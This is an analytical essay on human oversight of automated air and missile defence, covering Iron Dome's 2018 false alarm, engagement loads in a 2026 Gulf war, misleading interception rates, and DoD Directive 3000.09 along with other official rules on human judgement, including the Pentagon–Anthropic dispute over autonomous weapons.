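In March 2018, Iron Dome misidentified machine-gun fire in Gaza as rockets, and the crew fired about ten interceptors. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, quotes Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, then head of Israel's air defences. He said the bullets had "acted like a ballistic missile in every way" and that the crew had five seconds to decide. The army had raised the system's sensitivity because it expected demonstrations in Gaza. Haimovich denied any human or technical error and said the battery commander had made the right decision.

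His defence is reasonable if a false alarm wastes only an interceptor. Suppose a rocket that reaches the community does $2 million of harm on average, and an interceptor costs $50,000 and hits 90% of the time. Firing is worthwhile if the chance that the rocket is real exceeds about 3%. In Ynetnews' *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, Haimovich also said he would intercept threats in routine times that he would let through in an emergency. That makes sense too, since a large attack makes each interceptor more valuable.

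A false alarm can also lead to fighting, a risk that a calculation based on where rockets land leaves out. The Times of Israel's *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (2018) reports that after this false alarm the army fired tank shells at two Hamas positions, possibly because it believed that the gunfire, part of a Hamas exercise, had been aimed at Israel. If each false alarm had a 1% chance of starting fighting that cost $100 million, the threshold in the example would rise from 3% to about 38%.

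Knowledge of the exercise, which the radar could not supply, would have given a battery commander a reason to doubt the label. But five seconds is very little time to remember the exercise and overrule the system. Whoever had raised the sensitivity beforehand probably had the most influence over this engagement.

### Systems that can fire without approval

Patriot and Aegis crews can either approve each shot or let the system fire unless they stop it. The U.S. Navy says Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at very short range, can search for targets, track them, fire and assess the result by itself. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers its last 2 km in less than 7 seconds, so a crew that waited to approve each burst would often be too late. The crew mainly decides when to switch the gun to automatic.

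| System and mode | What people decide | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome, as its officers describe it | Whether to fire at each target | No shot |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Whether to fire at each target | No shot |
| Patriot, automatic | When to use the mode, and whether to stop a shot | The system fires |
| Aegis | How much to automate, then approval or veto | Depends on the setting |
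| Phalanx, automatic | When to use the mode, and whether to stop firing | The gun fires |

How much control people have depends on the system, its mode and, in Israel, the action being taken. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, note that a radar detection there can trigger a public warning within seconds with no human involved, under rules that officials wrote in advance and rehearsed against thousands of real launches. Keeping a person in the decision to intercept but not in the decision to warn is a sensible use of a few seconds, because a false interception launches a missile, while a false siren frightens people and sends them to shelters.

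### Drones need a different judgement

Impact prediction works for unguided rockets because they can't change course. A drone can turn, circle or go back, so extending its present path is an unreliable way to predict where it will end up.

Drones are often slower, which gives people time to consult. Lieutenant O described calling a higher official for permission before shooting down a surveillance drone. In July 2014, a Patriot officer, Ron Shavit, noticed an unfamiliar object on a crowded radar screen and radioed the commander of the air force, who approved the shot. Shavit told Ynetnews that such a decision takes between 10 and 45 seconds. Chen Shaked, an officer with Arrow, Israel's system for intercepting ballistic missiles at high altitude, could not consult anyone when a missile came from Syria in 2017, because it could have landed before a superior answered.

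More time does not guarantee a correct identification. In January 2024, an attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, the attacker arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. A rule to hold fire when in doubt would have protected the friendly drone but let the attacker through.

### The load in the 2026 war

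Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours in 2026 show how much work a defence may face. *Iran conflict 2026* (Barton, 2026) collects the official counts up to the end of March. Two later statements from the United Arab Emirates continue the country's series, both published by Aletihad: *UAE air defences engage 17 ballistic missiles, 35 UAVs* (2026) and *UAE air defence systems engage 12 ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles* (2026).

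| Country, total up to | Ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, 31 March | 433 | 19 | 1,977 |
| UAE, 8 April | 537 | 26 | 2,256 |
| UAE, 4 May | 549 | 29 | 2,260 |
| Kuwait, 31 March | 312 | – | 636 |

By 1 April, Bahrain had reported that it had "intercepted and destroyed" 186 missiles and 419 drones, without separating the types of missile. The UAE and Kuwait counted what they had "engaged", so their totals are not strictly comparable with Bahrain's.

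From 28 February to 31 March, the UAE engaged about 76 objects a day, or one every 19 minutes. At even intervals, they would leave plenty of time for each decision, but attackers try to send them together. On 8 April the UAE engaged 17 ballistic missiles and 35 drones. If all 52 had arrived within ten minutes, a single control centre would have had under 12 seconds for each, about as long as Kaza and colleagues' volunteers needed to label one object. Several batteries would share that work if their crews agreed on who was handling each track.

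The load was also very uneven. The UAE's totals for 8 April and 4 May differ only by the 12 ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and four drones that it engaged on 4 May, so its published count had not risen for almost four weeks. Crews had to watch for attacks throughout that period, although most of what flew past was presumably harmless. The May totals are not final, as Pavithran reports further engagements in July in *UAE air defences intercept missiles and drones amid ongoing threats*.

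Lieutenant N, an Israeli officer, took over an Iron Dome battery near Gaza on the morning of 7 October 2023. About 3,000 rockets came in four hours, or one every five seconds across all the batteries. She told The Jerusalem Post that the work became "all automatic in your head" and that it was better to rely on training and instinct than to analyse. This may well have been the best way to defend the towns, but it gives operators little chance to catch the machine's mistakes. Fatigue adds to the problem. According to Ynetnews' *'There are nights we'll never forget'*, Arrow operators train for two years and then work shifts of 24 hours or longer.

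The Gulf states' counts do not include which software was used in each engagement, so they are not evidence for or against AI advice. Peck reports that Northrop Grumman announced in July 2026 that it would work with the AI company Camgian on missile defence, and that BAE and Scale AI have a similar partnership. Neither partnership is evidence that a crew used the resulting software in the war. There is slightly more detail about intelligence work in Israel's earlier war in Gaza, where analysts used new data tools to study Hamas's firing patterns and work out where its launchers probably were. That work helps commanders prepare, but it is not advice on whether to approve a shot.

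### Golden Dome and the moving line

The United States plans more automation for Golden Dome, a proposed network of sensors, satellites and interceptors to protect its territory from missiles. General Michael Guetlein, who heads the programme, said on 14 September 2026 that its command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and would become more automated as the threat accelerated. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the command system.

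A human check is most useful in peacetime because, as the earlier IFF example showed, the same alert is far more likely to be false when few tracks are hostile. During a large attack, people also have less time to check each alert.

A surprise attack begins while the system is still in its peacetime setting, and the first missiles may leave too little time to switch. If software makes the switch, a false alarm could remove the human check when it is needed. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who work in the industry and support the programme, ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens when an adversary learns what triggers the switch. Headquarters and a battery can also have different ideas of which mode is in force, as happened in the second Patriot accident of 2003.

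Gopalaswamy and Dant want officials to write the rules in advance and rehearse them, as Israel does for its sirens. This is sound advice, but the United States would have to rely on simulated attacks to test its rules. Israel could test its own against thousands of real rockets, and the United States has no comparable record of attacks on its territory.

Interceptors in orbit make the problem harder. Each one can reach a missile only while the missile's engine is burning and only if its orbit has brought it close enough. In a large attack, software would have to match hundreds of launches to passing interceptors and separate real missiles from decoys and debris. People could set the policy for those choices but could not approve each one.

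In January 2026, Guetlein named a basic command system and the integration of interceptors as his priorities for two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first two large tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons. One took place in June at the White Sands missile range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the next year, but these depend on funding that Congress had not approved when he spoke in August. Gibson described testing whether the parts connect, but did not indicate how often operators would notice that they had passed on a wrong label.

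The Pentagon's September request for bids on AI to identify space and missile threats leaves open how much control people would have. According to Peck, the software would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports, then alert an analyst in the loop, a person on the loop or an automated process. It would show the results to people as pictures and send them directly to other machines.

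The software must handle 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute and bursts of up to five gigabytes, nearly three hours' worth at 30 megabytes a minute. An operator could not check that much raw data during an attack and would have to rely on the summary. Bidders must show that their products are faster and more accurate than existing systems, but this does not establish whether an analyst using the new software would catch its errors.

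### Why interception rates reveal little about oversight

An interception rate is usually the share of targets that the defence hit among those it fired at. Suppose Iron Dome's software flags 100 real rockets and 20 false alarms, and interceptors hit 90% of the rockets they are fired at. Three very different crews could then report the same rate:

| Crew | False alarms stopped | Real rockets wrongly let through | Rockets hit | Rate |
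|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Catches most false alarms | 18 of 20 | 0 | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 2 of 20 | 10 | 81 of 90 | 90% |

Counting shots at false alarms as misses would distinguish the first two crews. Counting every rocket that threatened a town would reveal the third crew's shortcomings. A rate that did both would still combine the performance of the radar, the interceptors and the crew in one number.

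Reported interception rates have depended heavily on which rockets are counted. Israel claimed that Iron Dome stopped 85% of the rockets it engaged in 2012 and 92% in 2014. The Conversation's *As missiles fly, a look at Israel's Iron Dome interceptor*, by a researcher who studied those conflicts, estimates that it stopped less than 32% of all threatening rockets in 2012 and 59% to 75% in 2014. The 2014 figures can both be right, because the lower one includes rockets that threatened towns no battery was defending. The researcher suspects that the official 2012 rate was too high.

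The estimates rely partly on insurance claims. Claims per rocket fell from 6.7 in the 2006 Lebanon war to 2.4 in 2008–2009, before Iron Dome existed, partly because rockets from Gaza carried smaller warheads. The rate was 2.9 in 2012, when Iron Dome was in use. After adjusting for warhead size, the researcher found little change until 2014. Deaths per rocket also fell over these wars, but sirens and shelters save lives too.

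A success rate that combines different types of target can hide poor results against the most dangerous ones. Ynetnews' *‘Failures happen, you can’t stop’* reports a success rate of over 99% for missiles and drones together in an earlier war with Iran. If a defence faced the UAE's numbers of drones and ballistic missiles up to 31 March, and stopped 99% of the drones but only 80% of the ballistic missiles, its combined rate would be about 96%, even though 87 ballistic missiles would have got through.

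Governments also choose which period and which types of damage their figures cover. After a fault let rockets through in May 2023, Israel's air force published an interception rate of 90.5%. Ynetnews' *IDF probe finds, fixes Iron Dome glitch during Gaza barrage* says this rate covers the time after the repair. All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* quotes an Israeli security official who complained in 2026 that falling fragments had caused damage all over the country that was "hardly being counted at all". The Gulf totals count only the missiles and drones engaged, so they omit any shots at friendly aircraft, which American commanders say crews fired over Kuwait.

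Human oversight would be easier to measure with Iron Dome than with most systems. When an officer lets a rocket fall, the place where it lands shows whether the prediction was right. For an intercepted rocket, analysts could calculate the landing point from its radar track before the hit. They would then need to compare both kinds of result with what the software proposed and what the officer did. Israeli crews already hold a debriefing after an interception, so some of this data probably exists, but the published rates leave out every case in which an officer overruled the software.

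## Official rules: what counts as human judgement when seconds remain

An Iron Dome officer who approves a shot within three to five seconds is a human in the loop, but how much judgement the officer can exercise in that time is debatable. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying how long a person must have to decide or what they must know. It also exempts many supervised missile defences from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

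### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build weapons so that "commanders and operators" can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Including commanders matters because they may exercise their judgement hours before operators do, by choosing a mode or an area. For weapons that need senior approval, reviewers check that the design allows for judgement in both planning and use.

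The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, relates its categories to the idea of a person in or on the loop. Applied to air defence, they look like this:

| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The system, but an operator can stop it | Patriot or Phalanx in automatic mode |
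| Other autonomous | The system, with no operator in a position to stop it | An interceptor that hunts for drones by itself after losing its radio link |

The directive does not require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase was not in the original 2012 policy, and it is not in the 2023 text either. The paper mentions a counter-drone officer who wrongly believed that the policy required a human in the loop. The confusion continued in June 2026, when a defence official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". An officer who believes this may insist on approving each shot, even when drones arrive too fast for that, or may assume that someone else is approving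 the shots.

A weapon also counts as semi-autonomous if software finds, tracks, identifies and ranks the targets and times the shot, provided the operator decides which ones to engage. This holds whether the operator checks each track or approves every proposal within a second. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole class of target. One press of a button could therefore authorise engaging a salvo of six incoming missiles without making the weapon autonomous.

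### The exemption for missile defence

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A supervised system needs neither approval if it does both of the following:

- It fires at materiel, meaning equipment as opposed to people.
- It provides local defence for a staffed installation or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft against attacks that are time-critical or that come in overwhelming numbers.

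A related exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The services must still test exempt systems, train operators, review the systems' legality and meet the rules for displays. But senior officials from outside the programme do not have to confirm that the services have done so.

The exemption depends on what the designers intend the weapon to hit. A weapon meant only for materiel can still kill people when identification fails, as Patriot did when it shot down the Tornado.

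The limits of the exemption are also unclear. A city may not count as an "installation", and the orbital interceptors planned for Golden Dome would be hard to describe as local defence. Systems outside the exemption would need the full review, unless the deputy defence secretary waived it for urgent military need.

The directive applies only to weapons, so it may not cover some decision aids. An aid built into a Patriot battery is part of the weapon, but the same program may not be if it runs on a separate laptop and only advises the crew. A wrong label does the same harm in either case. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself be treated as a weapon system. That would close much of the gap in the directive's coverage.

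### The rewrite due in September 2026

In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required yearly reviews after that. In late July, Tan described the update as still pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force in December 2026.

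Senator Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order (Gallego, 2026). He worried that a hasty revision could endanger American and allied forces, and asked how the department would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited human judgement. His office lists six questions, including how the new directive will prevent friendly fire by autonomous or AI-enabled systems. He told NOTUS the following week that he had received no reply.

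Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, is less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would like Congress to write the human role in the use of force into law. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it would not define that phrase.

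### Britain, the United Nations and the Red Cross

Other official texts use different terms, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several of these texts. Britain's 2024 rules for military AI require "appropriate human oversight", while its wider policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO asks for appropriate judgement and care, and for clear human responsibility.

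The British policy, published in 2022, gives the example of a warship facing hypersonic missiles, where the defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react. Under the policy, a person need not approve each shot in such cases, because people can exercise control through the limits they set beforehand. The American exemption instead removes a layer of review for similar systems.

In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. Australia did not join them. The group's working draft of May 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the language of judgement with that of control, though later drafts may differ. The draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without a person intervening, which on its face includes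 a Patriot battery in automatic mode.

The International Committee of the Red Cross treats autonomous weapons that target people differently from those that target objects. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on the first kind and on any autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Under its proposal, other autonomous weapons, including most missile defences, would be lawful within limits on their targets, area, duration and scale. Militaries could use them only where no civilians were present, and only if a person could intervene and switch them off. The Committee accepts that decision-support software may inform an attack, but wants people to make the legal judgements and to have enough time to question the software's output.

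### Can a person exercise judgement in advance?

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the American directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. Critics who want meaningful human control argue that approval is not control if the person lacks the time or information to refuse. Laboratory and accident evidence partly supports them. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but their main check relied on the same evidence the software had already used.

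Defenders of the directive could reply that a commander can exercise judgement in advance, by writing rules of engagement, drawing protected zones and deciding when a battery may fire automatically. These decisions can draw on intelligence and flight schedules, which an operator with seconds left might have no time to consult.

But the judgement that counts may not be the commander's. If no commander looked at Patriot's broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles before the 2003 invasion, automatic fire in Iraq carried out a choice that developers had made for other purposes. Advance judgement counts only if the commander knows the settings and can change them.

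### A 90-second engagement

Suppose a hypersonic missile will hit a base 90 seconds after detection. Sensor delays take 10 seconds, and the interceptor must launch at least 25 seconds before impact, which leaves the operator 55 seconds to decide. An operator who examines the track for 12 seconds still has 43 to query another unit, so approval could be a real check if that unit has its own radar data. If ten missiles arrive together, the operator has an average of 5.5 seconds for each, and the critics are right that pressing "approve" would add little.

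A commander could set a rule in advance that allows automatic fire at any track heading for the base faster than 1,500 m/s. Airliners cruise at about 250 m/s, and no fighter comes close to 1,500 m/s, so the rule separates missiles from aircraft more reliably than a hurried operator could.

The rule does not protect against false tracks like the one that led to the F/A-18 shooting, because a false track can also meet a speed condition. The commander could require a second radar to confirm the track, and bar automatic fire while friendly aircraft are where the interceptor might home in on them. Software can check both conditions within seconds if the second radar has the missile in view and the friendly aircraft report their positions.

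### A crowded civil air route

Speed does not help an operator distinguish an airliner from a cruise missile that flies equally fast. With the radar and interceptor from the first worked example, a missile flying at 250 m/s leaves the operator about 84 seconds to decide. That is enough time for several checks, but they help little if the only evidence is a silent transponder and an unanswered radio call. The captain of the Vincennes had more time and still did not receive the correct altitude.

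Judgement made in advance can also be very poor on such a route. The standing order on the Vincennes treated even airliners leaving Iran as assumed enemies. But a rule that protects everything inside the corridor would also protect an attacker flying there.

Limits on time may help more. Suppose 400 airliners a day cross the area, and the software mistakes one in 10,000 for a missile:

| Arrangement | Average time between shots at airliners |
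|---|---|
| Automatic fire all day | 25 days |
| A person approves each shot and catches half the errors | 50 days |
| Automatic fire for 30 minutes a day, no fire otherwise | 1,200 days |

The last arrangement looks best only because it leaves the area undefended for most of the day. It makes sense if intelligence gives good warning of attacks. The figures are also based on a constant error rate for the software, but crews may raise its sensitivity during an alert, as Israel's army did near Gaza in 2018.

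The Red Cross's limits would rule out automatic fire while airliners are using the route. A commander would have to close the route first or keep a person approving each shot. This seems right when the crew has over a minute to decide and live flight data from civil controllers. If a low-flying missile leaves only ten seconds, approval offers little protection, and closing the route is the more important decision.

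### Missile defence in the Anthropic dispute

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was partly about where to draw these lines. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that such weapons might one day be necessary but that current models were not reliable enough for them.

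Missile defence was part of the argument. The Washington Post reported that month that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called that account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. In March, the Associated Press reported that Michael had again used a missile defence example, this time a hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond.

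If Anthropic's account is right, the two sides disagreed about who could set limits on other uses, not about missile defence itself. Their different definitions made the positions harder to compare. Under the directive, a Patriot battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even with an operator watching it. Amodei used "fully autonomous" for weapons that take people out of the loop entirely, which seems to exclude that battery.

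Michael's example is a good argument for firing automatically at hypersonic missiles, but not at slower targets flying among airliners. It is also unclear what a language model would add in those 90 seconds, since ordinary software can already assign interceptors almost instantly.

### Duties that testers can check

Several of the directive's design duties are specific enough to test. The Department of Defense does not prescribe the tests below, but each follows from a duty in its text:

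| Duty | Possible test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take | Freeze the screen and ask what will happen if nobody acts | How many operators must answer correctly |
| Give clear feedback on the system's status | Disable IFF and time how long the crew takes to notice | The longest acceptable delay |
| Let trained operators switch functions on and off | Order a stop at random moments | The longest acceptable delay |
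| Keep engagements within the intended time and area, or stop or ask the operator | Send simulated targets across the boundary | How tightly commanders must draw the boundary |
| Keep critical safety features intact after software changes | Repeat the safety tests after each update | Which features are critical |

The first test might have revealed the misunderstanding about "ready" launchers that led to the F/A-18 being shot down, and the second would have been useful on the Gettysburg.

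A test of the stop control has to include the interceptor's flight. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An interceptor averaging 900 m/s covers 5 km in under six seconds. If operators need eight seconds to notice a mistake and react, they may press the stop button too late to save anyone, even if it works perfectly on a test bench.

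Other duties are closer to declarations. The services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgement, but a certificate does not show how often those operators reject a wrong label, which tests with planted errors would measure. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a system will work as expected, but the directive gives no figure. By the rule of three, even 100 trials without an error cannot rule out one wrongful shot in every 40 decisions. Designers are also expected to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's aims. Any weapon that fires carries some risk, but the directive does not set the acceptable level. A senior official must oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so figures may exist for particular weapons.

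The directive's definition of a system failure includes failures that can result from human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, or degraded communications. This makes it harder to blame the crew for a poor design. Designers have a duty to minimise such failures, and a test that excluded every operator mistake would miss some of them.

Outsiders can rarely check whether any of this happens. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming. According to NOTUS, the Senate bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI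 safety testing with Congress. The testing details would be more useful than the incident reports for judging operators if they covered tests with planted errors, because incident reports leave out the wrong labels that crews caught.
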